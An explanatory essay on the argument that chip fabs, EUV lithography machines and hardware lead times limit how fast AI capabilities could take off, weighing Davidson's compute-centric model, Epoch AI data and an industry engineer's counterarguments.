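# The chip fabrication bottleneck objection to hardware-driven fast AI takeoff

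## What hardware-driven fast takeoff means and what the objection says

A fast takeoff is a transition, in a few years or less, from economically important AI to AI far beyond human ability. It is hardware-driven if growth in the number or quality of chips supplies much of the acceleration. In this feedback loop, AI helps people make more and better chips, which then run more and better AI. According to the chip fabrication bottleneck objection, the loop is too slow for a fast takeoff. Chip factories, the machines inside them and the capital projects around them take years to complete, so computing power cannot surge in time, even if a very capable AI plans the work.

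The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument leaves open whether the machine improves through a better program, better chips or more chips. The strength of the bottleneck objection differs greatly among the three.

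### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits Good's circle into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and anything else that needs no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI makes chips better by taking over research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by building and running the factories and mining the raw materials.

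Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and adjusting an existing one takes much less. A better chip design takes many months to have much effect. Factories can start printing it within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate, from how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue doubles, that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Building a new fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, takes years.

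These are central estimates, and the range within one loop can be as wide as the gap between loops. A new Nvidia design can often go straight into production, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until the improved machine is built and installed in a fab. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time one pass through a loop takes its "generation time". His examples range from seconds, for rewriting the software scaffold around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography.

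The loops define three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, better software is enough for rapid, accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, but not automated factories. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI labs can generate the training data for it themselves. Much semiconductor know-how passes from master to apprentice outside the AI labs, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production requires advanced robots, which have progressed relatively slowly. A hardware-driven fast takeoff is an AI-technology or full-stack explosion that finishes within a few years.

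Davidson and colleagues estimate that the slowest loop, chip production, is also the most likely to accelerate once it gets going. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design adds to that, so they put the chance that the chip production loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 80%. They put it at about 65% for the chip technology loop, partly because each past doubling of hardware research inputs coincided with roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. Both estimates exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The bottleneck objection is compatible with these estimates because it concerns how long the loop takes, and a loop that can sustain acceleration may still be slow.

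The oldest formal version of the hardware argument makes the dispute easy to see. Ord retells it from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because human researchers work at it, and AI then replaces the researchers. Once speed has doubled, the researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

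2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The objection is to the assumption that each doubling takes half as long as the last. Faster researchers finish their thinking sooner, but they don't shorten the time it takes to print, ship and install the chips that the next round of thinking runs on. If no doubling can take less than a year, the series becomes 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ordinary exponential growth at one doubling a year. Ord proves more generally that if generation time has any lower bound above zero, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, no matter how much each cycle adds.

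The objection needs both a long hardware cycle and a modest gain per cycle, because a cycle that took a year but multiplied computing power by a hundred each time would still produce a fast takeoff. Its defenders tend to argue much more carefully for the long cycle than for the modest gain.

History gives the objectors some support on how strong the feedback is. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the chip industry has used better hardware in its own work for decades. The industry grew faster than the world economy throughout, but its growth never became explosive. However, people did most of the thinking in those decades, and the same essay allows that AI could substitute for labour to a degree that earlier chips could not.

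### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the big design companies employ tens of thousands of people and take a year or longer to design a cutting-edge AI chip. They then send files describing the chip's physical layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

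TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It did 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review for 2026. Its fabs build chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, through thousands of steps that deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another. This can take months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. These machines print features smaller than a virus and can weigh 165 tons.

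The patterned silicon does the arithmetic, but it needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the memory and silicon in a single package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the components of AI chips from four large designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. That sum excludes the data centers the chips need to run, which must provide networking, cooling and about 1,000 watts of power for each chip.

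Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and which step is slowest changes over time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. The objection focuses on fabs and EUV machines because their supply looks hardest to increase quickly. Anyone who found a way around them would still need enough memory and electricity.

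### What "more computing power" can mean

People on both sides of the debate confuse three quantities: the number of chips made per year, the computing power of each chip, and the compute stock, which is all the AI chips installed at a given time. Multiplying the first two gives the computing capacity added to the stock each year.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that shipments of the TPU, Google's AI chip, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 units. Their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about a fifth more powerful. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip grows about 1.6-fold a year over the long run. Together, these figures suggest that the number of chips also grows about 1.6-fold a year.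 This is rough because the figures come from different datasets, but it implies that about half of recent growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from better chips. Some of that improvement is hard to repeat. Designers gained a lot by reducing the precision of numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and they have little left to cut.

Mixing up these quantities can make the bottleneck look much tighter or looser than it is. John Coleman, an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, defends the objection in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. His baseline is an industry projection that manufacturing capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. That projection covers what fabs can make for all customers, while the figure of 2.5-fold growth, or 150% a year, covers only the computing power of AI chips, so the two are compatible. Better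 chips explain part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from AI chips taking a growing share of advanced fabs' output, which can't continue once they have all of it.

The stock of computing power responds more slowly than any of its inputs. Suppose fabs make as many chips in a year as already exist, and a new design doubles the computing power of each chip. After a year of making the new chip, the stock would be three times its old level, compared with twice if fabs had kept making the old one, a gain of only 50%. But the stock is already large (the five biggest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025), and its owners can move chips from one use to another without waiting for a fab to make more.

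Most models of takeoff use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result raises effective compute tenfold, or by one order of magnitude (OOM), just as ten times as many chips would. Davidson and colleagues estimate that three OOMs of effective compute have recently produced one jump in ability the size of that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They also estimate that chip technology could add about 6 OOMs before it reaches physical limits, chip production on Earth about 5 more, and software about 13.

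Effective compute counts hardware and software in one unit, which the argument needs. But Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might leave an AI system poor at work that nobody can score cleanly, so a surge in effective compute doesn't guarantee AI far beyond human ability in every field.

### The premises, and where the replies attack them

In its strongest form the objection goes like this:

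1. A hardware-driven fast takeoff needs computing power to grow much faster than it does now.
2. Growth that fast needs new fabs and new lithography machines.
3. Fabs and lithography machines take years to build, and AI cannot shorten this much.
4. Therefore growth in computing power is capped for the duration of the takeoff.

Simple arithmetic supports premise 1. At the present pace of 2.5-fold a year, chips alone would take about two and a half years to increase computing power tenfold and seven and a half to increase it a thousandfold, or one GPT-sized jump. That is too slow to count as a fast takeoff. The premise is weaker if chips only have to supply part of the growth. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. On that figure, chips at today's pace already contribute two fifths of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

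Compute-centric models cast the most doubt on premise 2, that faster growth needs new fabs and lithography machines. These models, the best known of which is in Tom Davidson's 2023 report, treat effective compute as the main driver of AI progress. Better chip designs get more computation out of existing fabs. Reallocation, or moving existing chips or fab capacity from other uses to AI research and training, needs no construction.

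Premise 3 is about what AI can do to physical lead times, the wait between deciding to add capacity and that capacity starting to produce. Current trends favour the objection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates, as a best guess, that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of lead time. The main reply is that robots would build fabs faster than we do today. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. Davidson and colleagues also sketch a rapid scenario in which a large software explosion happens first, within months, and the resulting AI then cuts the delays in the two chip loops. But by the time this reply applies, most of the takeoff may already have happened through software.

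The step from premise 3 to the conclusion can also fail. A lead time delays capacity but doesn't limit how much eventually arrives, and fabs ordered three years before a takeoff would open in the middle of it. To show that capacity is capped, the objector needs a throughput limit, meaning a limit on how much the industry can make per year. ASML's output of EUV machines is the obvious candidate.

People draw two conclusions from these four statements. The narrow one is that the chip production loop cannot be fast. The broad one is that there will be no fast takeoff at all. Even if all four statements are true, the broad conclusion needs a further premise, that AI cannot keep improving quickly without many more chips. The software loop directly challenges that premise, and the chip technology loop challenges it only to the extent that it can run on existing fabs.

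Coleman objects only to a fast takeoff driven by hardware. He imagines AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed, and guesses that it would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by 20 to 30% over the next two or three years, from 14% a year to 17 or 18%. He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in under a year, if AI found algorithms that get much more out of the same hardware.

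## The case that chip factories and lithography machines cap growth

The more computing power an AI lab wants, the slower the supplier it has to wait for. In 2025 Epoch AI set out what a lab has to do at each level of spending, and how long it then waits between planning a project and deploying the model that comes out of it:

| What the lab needs | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
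| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A lab can rent a few thousand chips from a cloud company at a few days' notice. To get tens of thousands, it usually has to buy them, and hundreds of thousands often require a new data center. For an order of around $30 billion, fabs need more equipment. Most of it comes from ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the fab then has to install it and raise its yield (the share of chips that work). A $300 billion order might be for tens or hundreds of millions of chips. That would require new fabs, since TSMC made one to two million H100s, Nvidia's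 leading AI chip at the time, in 2024. TSMC expected construction of its Arizona fab to take about three years. Permits and planning can add more time, so Epoch AI estimates four or five years.

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises tenfold four times, and the wait rises from almost nothing to between four and five years. Epoch AI's rule is therefore that each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly one year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects one around 2035 because lead times lengthen.

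The slope of this rule is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is a year, but in its closing caveats it uses eight months as the central figure and says it could be four. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, a government could run a crash program, and robots might speed up construction. Colossus is weak evidence about fabs, though, because xAI only had to house and connect chips that existing fabs could make. Epoch AI gives no example of a fab built that quickly.

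### Why a delay alone does not cap growth

Long lead times don't cap growth if chipmakers order early enough. If they kept ordering five years ahead, capacity would follow the same curve as it would with no lead time. Growth is capped only if something prevents the huge orders this would take, either because nobody dares to pay for them or because nobody can fill them.

Epoch AI thinks investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion all at once, because it would cost at least a thousand times as much and they would lose most of that money if the returns disappointed. It expects them to expand about tenfold at a time and to see what each expansion earns before paying for the next. Growth would then be limited by how long each step takes. If a tenfold step takes two years, computing power can grow at most 3.2-fold a year. If it takes four and a half years, as it might with new fabs, the maximum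 falls to 1.7-fold a year, below the 2.2-fold a year at which OpenAI was expanding.

The 2023 essay on AI and the semiconductor industry also argues that open-source models and publicly owned AI services limit the profits an AI company can keep, which makes large, lumpy investments harder to justify.

Investors have become less cautious since then. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said that chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers and committing to more machines as a result. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reported that chipmakers had also begun to make down payments on their orders. By October, some were interested in ordering for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Ordering three or four years ahead largely cancels the effect of the lead time, so the case for a cap then depends on whether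 ASML can fill the orders.

### How many machines ASML can make

ASML can't currently fill all its orders. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard kind. (A newer high-NA kind can print finer features, but Intel has only recently started using it in production.) ASML planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Together, the two increases would raise annual output by 69%, from 65 machines to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

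In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", as quoted in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to exceed the second of two planned 30% annual increases in output. At 30% growth a year, its annual output would take almost nine years to rise tenfold.

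More money doesn't quickly produce more machines. According to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026), an EUV machine has over 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on about 200 main suppliers for it, with roughly 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain. Zeiss makes the key optics and Trumpf the lasers. ASML can pay for a bigger assembly hall, but it can't fully use the space unless Zeiss can make more mirrors.

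Even a surge in EUV machine production would take years to add much to the compute stock. New machines add to those that fabs already have, and the chips those fabs print add to the chips already in data centers. Suppose, for round numbers, that fabs have 300 EUV machines and ASML ships 65 a year. If ASML doubled its shipments overnight, fabs would have 430 machines a year later instead of 365. They could then print at most 18% more chips than otherwise, and the compute stock would barely have changed. This is probably the best argument for the objection, because it holds no matter how clever the AI planning the surge is.

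ASML's output is less tightly limited than its plans suggest, though. The 65 machines of 2026 are over 50% more than it shipped in 2025. According to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026), neither of the 30% increases requires new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where ASML assembles its machines. The plans therefore show what ASML can make in its existing buildings after waiting for firm orders before expanding, not the most it could have made if it had started building earlier. It began work on a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

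ASML also sells upgrades that increase the output of machines already in fabs. Many of these upgrades are software, so fabs benefit almost immediately and lose little machine time. Such upgrades avoid the slow build-up described above because they apply to all of a fab's compatible machines, not just this year's deliveries.

### What a fixed delay does rule out

Even with unlimited money, a minimum delay rules out infinite growth in finite time, as Ord proved. A simple equation shows why. Let x(t) be the level of computing power at time t, and suppose that it grows according to

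x′(t) = k · x(t)^(1+e),

where k is a positive constant. If e = 0, this is ordinary exponential growth. If e is above 0, each doubling is quicker than the last, and x becomes infinite at a finite time, t = 1/(e · k · x(0)^e). Now suppose that new capacity takes a fixed time d to arrive, so that growth depends on the level of computing power at time t − d:

x′(t) = k · x(t−d)^(1+e).

For the first stretch of length d, the right-hand side contains only values of x from before the start. Those are finite, so x is still finite at the end of the stretch. The second stretch depends only on values from the first, so x is finite at the end of it too, and the same is true of every later stretch, however large e is.

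In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds observes that any singularity-like curve requires the delay between a technical advance and its deployment to approach zero. Such delays include the time companies need to rearrange their work around a new AI system. The reviewer asks Davidson to argue explicitly that the delay would approach zero, to justify his approximation some other way, or to put the delays into his model.

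This gives the objection only limited support, because a fast takeoff doesn't need infinite growth. Take k = 1 per year, e = 1 and a starting level of x = 1. Without a delay, x becomes infinite after one year. With a one-year delay, and x constant at 1 until the start, x reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three, 78 after four and over a thousand after five. The delay therefore postpones explosive growth in computing power by only a few years. To keep growth slow for longer, k must be small, meaning that the computing power available now adds only modestly to what the industry can produce next. That is a claim about throughput, and whether it stays true depends on what AI can do for chip production.

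### Whether AI can speed up chip production

People in the chip industry tend to doubt that a shortage of thinking limits production. The 2023 semiconductor essay argues that ideas don't limit progress in large-scale industry the way they might limit basic research. In one of its two scenarios, AI becomes highly capable but doesn't much accelerate the other inputs to AI research. The essay discusses causes and warning signs but doesn't estimate growth rates.

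Coleman, the Samsung engineer, expects that very fast white-collar AI would raise growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% a year to 17 or 18%. After three years at those rates, fabs would have about 8 to 11% more capacity than they would have had without it.

Much of his argument concerns yield, which he works on. A wafer goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. Some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and sensors miss others. AI could analyze each batch far faster than people, but the fab would still have to run the next batch, and a wafer can take months to become finished chips. Leading fabs have historically needed one to two years of this trial and error.

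The machines and buildings also take a minimum time to complete. The engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. Burn-in, running equipment until any time-dependent faults appear, takes weeks or months. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and builders can't install equipment until the structure is complete.

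However, most of these are delays, which don't explain a growth rate of only 17 or 18%. If a machine takes five months to assemble, the first extra machine will take at least that long, but ASML could assemble twice as many side by side if it had the space, staff and parts. The same goes for burn-in and concrete. Yield supports the engineer's case better, because each experiment depends on the results of the last, so running more at once has limited benefit. Apart from yield, his estimate depends heavily on ASML's suppliers being slow to expand, and he gives few details about them.

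His baseline may also be too low. If fabs had about 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026, ASML's plans imply that the number will grow by 22 to 24% a year through 2028. Chip output may not grow as fast, because newer chips need more EUV steps and many of the machines go to memory makers. Still, the plans suggest that ordinary demand can raise growth by about as much as he expects from extraordinary AI.

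The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks but much less confident about what such AI could do, and he calls the size of the speed-up "ultimately a guess".

Davidson (2023) is more optimistic. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, he expects AI to automate a significant part of hardware research years before it can do all cognitive work, and to increase fab throughput or speed up the construction of new fabs. So computing power might already be growing very rapidly when AI first matches people at every cognitive task. But he adds that hardware progress may have become much harder by then, that physical experiments could hold it back, and that companies might deploy the earlier AI too late for it to matter.

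Davidson also makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI, with no additional machines or equipment, would raise the output of the whole economy about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. A fab depends much more on its machines than an average business does, so the sixfold figure is surely too high for chip production. But it is still far above 8 to 11%. ASML's software upgrades are the best current evidence for Davidson's side, since they show that better code can get more chips out of the same machines, though not how many more are possible.

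The engineer thinks even capable humanoid robots, the other possible way around the bottleneck, wouldn't change his estimate much. Leading fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal in a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before trusting it. He also doesn't think human labour is a lasting constraint, since a new technician can learn an entry-level job in eight to ten weeks.

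But this is mostly about robots that work inside fabs. Davidson and colleagues give the chip production loop a roughly 80% chance of acceleration, but they also assume robots outside fabs. Such robots could expand the suppliers that limit ASML, and perhaps find quicker ways to build a fab.

The two sides are also discussing different periods, so both could be right. The engineer's forecast covers the next two to three years and starts from today's fabs and suppliers. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which time lags at first hold progress to about its 2020–2024 pace, and effective compute starts doubling within months only later. For a takeoff that lasts two or three years, the engineer's conclusion seems safer, because someone would first have to build the robots, and most fabs that open in that time are already under construction.

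The evidence that would change the engineer's mind includes AI predicting yields accurately without physical wafer runs, bringing concrete to full strength in hours, or inventing a way of patterning chips that needs no EUV machines and that companies could scale up quickly. He would also give weight to cases from other industries, such as aerospace or drugs, in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error. The easiest sign to watch for is ASML's output rising from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would take growth of about 75% a year, while ASML's July plans would raise output to about 110.

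## The reply from compute-centric models: fab delays and the reallocation of existing compute

In Davidson's 2023 model, most of the growth during takeoff comes from better software, better chip designs and a larger share of existing chips going into AI training, so his reply to the objection doesn't depend on building fabs quickly. Before AI starts to help, the world's chip output takes about three years to double, which is about as long as the median takeoff lasts.

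### How the model works

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably automate the tasks within a year. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

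He measures the distance between these two levels in effective compute. His best guess is 4 OOMs, so training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much, but he thinks anything from 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible. The evidence is thin and mixed. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about 5 OOMs, whereas the relation between brain size and IQ suggests about 2.

AI developers cross this gap by increasing

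effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and "software" is the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson splits the dollars into world spending on computing power and the share that goes into the largest training run. He ignores increases in chip prices, so world spending represents the number of chips, and FLOP per dollar represents the power of each chip.

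Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add up. (The rates are continuous, so 31% means multiplying by e^0.31, or 1.36, each year.) In a toy model without any help from AI, Davidson guesses how fast each factor would grow once governments and companies recognise what AI is worth:

| Source of growth | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Better software | 31% |
| More powerful chips | about 39% on average |
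| More chips | 22% |
| Larger share of chips in one training run | 72%, up to a ceiling |

His totals imply the 39% rate, but the rate starts lower and rises as research spending accumulates. At the four rates combined, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share of chips reaches its ceiling, growth falls to 0.4 OOMs a year. If the larger share supplies 1 of the 4 OOMs, the other 3 take roughly 8 years (3 ÷ 0.4).

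The full model adds a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy, which speeds up that growth. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website where anyone can change the model's parameters. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the simulations.

### Slow fabs inside the model

In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson arrived at 22% growth in the number of chips by averaging the midpoints of three ranges: 15–30% from TSMC's revenue growth, 20–30% from wartime munitions and 10–25% from the time it takes to build a fab.

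Most countries he looked at raised munitions output by 20–45% a year in the Second World War. He lowered this range for chips because their supply chain is more complex, and because those countries refitted existing factories, which he thinks is impossible for cutting-edge chips. He also found that fabs take two to five years to build and assumed that the number of fabs could double in that time, which he considers an aggressive assumption. He would be surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%, and describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

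The guess has held up well so far. ASML's plans imply that the number of EUV machines in fabs will grow at close to this rate through 2028.

The model also includes a "hardware adoption delay" between designing a chip and releasing it. Davidson's best guess is one year, with a range of zero to two and a half years. The delay would be zero if existing production lines could make the new design immediately, and two and a half years is his estimate of how long it takes to build a fab. Even after the delay, the new chip takes months or years to become a large part of the compute stock, which the model tracks separately from annual production.

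A reader suggested that the delay could be much longer if ASML and other toolmakers also had to build factories, and Davidson agreed. He explained that the one-year figure is an average across improvements that do and don't need new fabs. He also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. The top of his range looks too low for a new fab, since Epoch AI's later estimate is four to five years.

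A bigger weakness is that the model in effect assumes fabs can expand as fast as the economy once AI speeds up growth. Spending on computing power, which stands for the number of chips, rises with world output, so if economic growth goes from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points. In the median simulation, world output doubles every 0.7 years by the time full automation is a year away, and fabs couldn't plausibly keep up. Davidson himself considers these growth rates too high, because the model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it.

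### What the 2023 simulations found

Takeoff took 8 years in the toy model, and about 12 when Davidson added further bottlenecks but still no help from AI. With that help, and his best guess for every parameter, it took about 5 years. Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters (a Monte Carlo analysis), and the median fell to about 3 years. The median is lower partly because the typical gap in these simulations was 3.3 OOMs instead of 4, and partly because AI research was easier to automate than other work in some of them.

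A tenth of the simulated takeoffs took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson's personal median was also 3 years, but he gave more probability to very short and very long takeoffs. All these times end when AI can do every cognitive task as well as people. He expected AI far beyond human ability to follow in less than a year, mainly through faster software progress.

In the simulations, the median doubling time one year before full automation is 0.2 years for software and 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar. Together with the 0.7-year doubling time for world output, these figures suggest that software supplies about half of the growth in effective compute, better chips a third and more chips a sixth. The split is rough because each median may come from a different simulation. An objector who rules out a surge in fab construction removes only the smallest part of this growth.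 To remove half, the objector must also show that better chips can't reach data centers in time.

### How far reallocation can go

Reallocating existing compute is the most direct challenge to the premise that faster growth needs new fabs, but each form of reallocation gives only a limited, one-time gain.

A single training run could use a larger share of existing chips. Davidson put the realistic maximum at about 10% of the world's computing power over a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 that left room to scale up the largest run by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and he expected this room to shrink to 1 or 2 orders of magnitude by 2030.

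Most of that room may already be gone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Suppose each could do 10^15 operations a second and training achieved 30% of that, as in one of Epoch AI's worked examples. The whole stock could do about 1.4 × 10^29 operations a year. A tenth of this is 28 times the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, then the largest known training run. The remaining room was therefore about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

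A single company would have less computing power to reallocate. Five cloud companies held about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 14% each on average. If one of them used all its chips for four months, it could train a model with about 13 times the computing power used to train Grok 4, but it would have to stop serving customers during those months.

Reallocation on this scale matters most if the gap is small. In many of the model's takeoffs of under a year, a developer crosses a narrow gap largely by putting far more of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson imagines a company buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a model with 100 times as much compute as the previous record. He points out that this jump is less likely if developers scale up training earlier, because less compute will be left to reallocate when AI becomes very capable.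 By that reasoning, the enormous training runs since 2023 have made a sudden takeoff through reallocation less likely.

An AI company can also switch chips from serving customers to running AI researchers and experiments. In the full model, the share of the world's computing power that runs AI software researchers rises quickly to a cap of about 20%.

AI companies seem to have started moving existing compute to research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. At that rate it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth must slow down soon. A lab that already uses a fifth of its computing power for research can raise that share at most fivefold, and doing so would eliminate the revenue that pays for its chips.

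The leading labs can also take chips from everyone else. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing capacity of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so the two labs' share of the total is probably rising. Their share can keep rising only until they have most of the total.

Shifting fab capacity from other products to AI chips could weaken the objection the most. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. (Logic chips do the arithmetic, as opposed to memory chips.) The rest went mostly into other products, such as phones and ordinary computers. If fabs switched all of that capacity to AI, they could make about eight times as many AI chips without any new EUV machines.

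Even if advanced fab capacity grew by only 14% a year, Coleman's baseline, and chips didn't improve, AI chip output could grow 2.5-fold a year for almost three years before AI used every advanced wafer. That is as long as the median takeoff in Davidson's simulations.

However, the same four companies already used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Chipmakers can therefore use the spare logic capacity only as fast as they expand memory and packaging. The spare capacity weakens the argument from EUV machines, but not the broader point that AI chip production needs new physical capacity.

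### What happens if hardware stops improving

The toy model makes it possible to test whether reallocation is enough by itself. Take the 4-OOM gap again, with 1 OOM from a larger share of chips, and suppose that the world stops adding computing power and chips stop getting better. Software must then supply the other 3 OOMs, a factor of 1,000. At 31% a year, this takes

ln(1,000) ÷ 0.31 ≈ 22 years,

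compared with about 8 when hardware grows normally. Even if reallocation supplied 2 OOMs, takeoff would take 15 years. Unless the gap is small, then, reallocation doesn't answer the objection, and software progress has to accelerate. To finish in three years with frozen hardware and 1 OOM from reallocation, software would have to become ten times as efficient every year.

Davidson is inconsistent about how fast reallocation happens. He says the largest run's share grows threefold a year and also that it grows 72% a year, but threefold growth is a continuous rate of 110%. His total of 0.7 OOMs a year fits the 72% figure. The inconsistency doesn't affect the 22 years, since the extra OOM arrives within about three years at either rate.

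Frozen hardware is a much stronger assumption than the objection requires. If hardware growth from additional chips stops but chip designs keep improving at the toy model's rate, takeoff takes about 10 years instead of 8. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because some better chips need new fabs, but it shows that little of the toy model's speed comes from fab construction.

The 31% was also a cautious guess. Davidson noted that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, and he assumed slower progress for the most capable AI. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, as more recent estimates suggest, the frozen-hardware takeoff shrinks from 22 years to a little over 6. That still isn't fast, and it depends on researchers keeping up the pace without more chips for experiments.

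### Newer data and newer models

Hardware has grown faster than Davidson expected. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. In the toy model, software and hardware together add the same amount each year once reallocation has run out. Part of the growth in computing power sold comes from reallocating fab capacity. Davidson knew that the AI chip market was growing quickly in 2022, but gave this little weight because reallocation accounted for part of it.

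The objectors can point to a slowdown since 2023, when growth was about sixfold after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. There are some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include Rubin, its next generation of chips.

Chip sales understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is more relevant to a takeoff driven by AIs doing research, which depends on how many of them can run at once and how fast.

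An early 2025 update of Davidson's model assumed faster growth in both hardware and software, with the effective compute of the largest models growing about 12-fold a year, up from 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. It also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needs far less effective compute than Davidson had thought. Together, these changes moved the projected date of full automation from around 2040 to around 2030, with a central scenario of 2027–28. The projected time between society recognizing AI's potential and full automation fell from four years to two or three.

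Some of that 12-fold growth can't last. The update put growth in the physical computing power of training runs at four- to fivefold a year. That was much faster than the compute stock was growing, so a larger share of chips had to go into training. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that labs could keep raising that share for only another one or two years.

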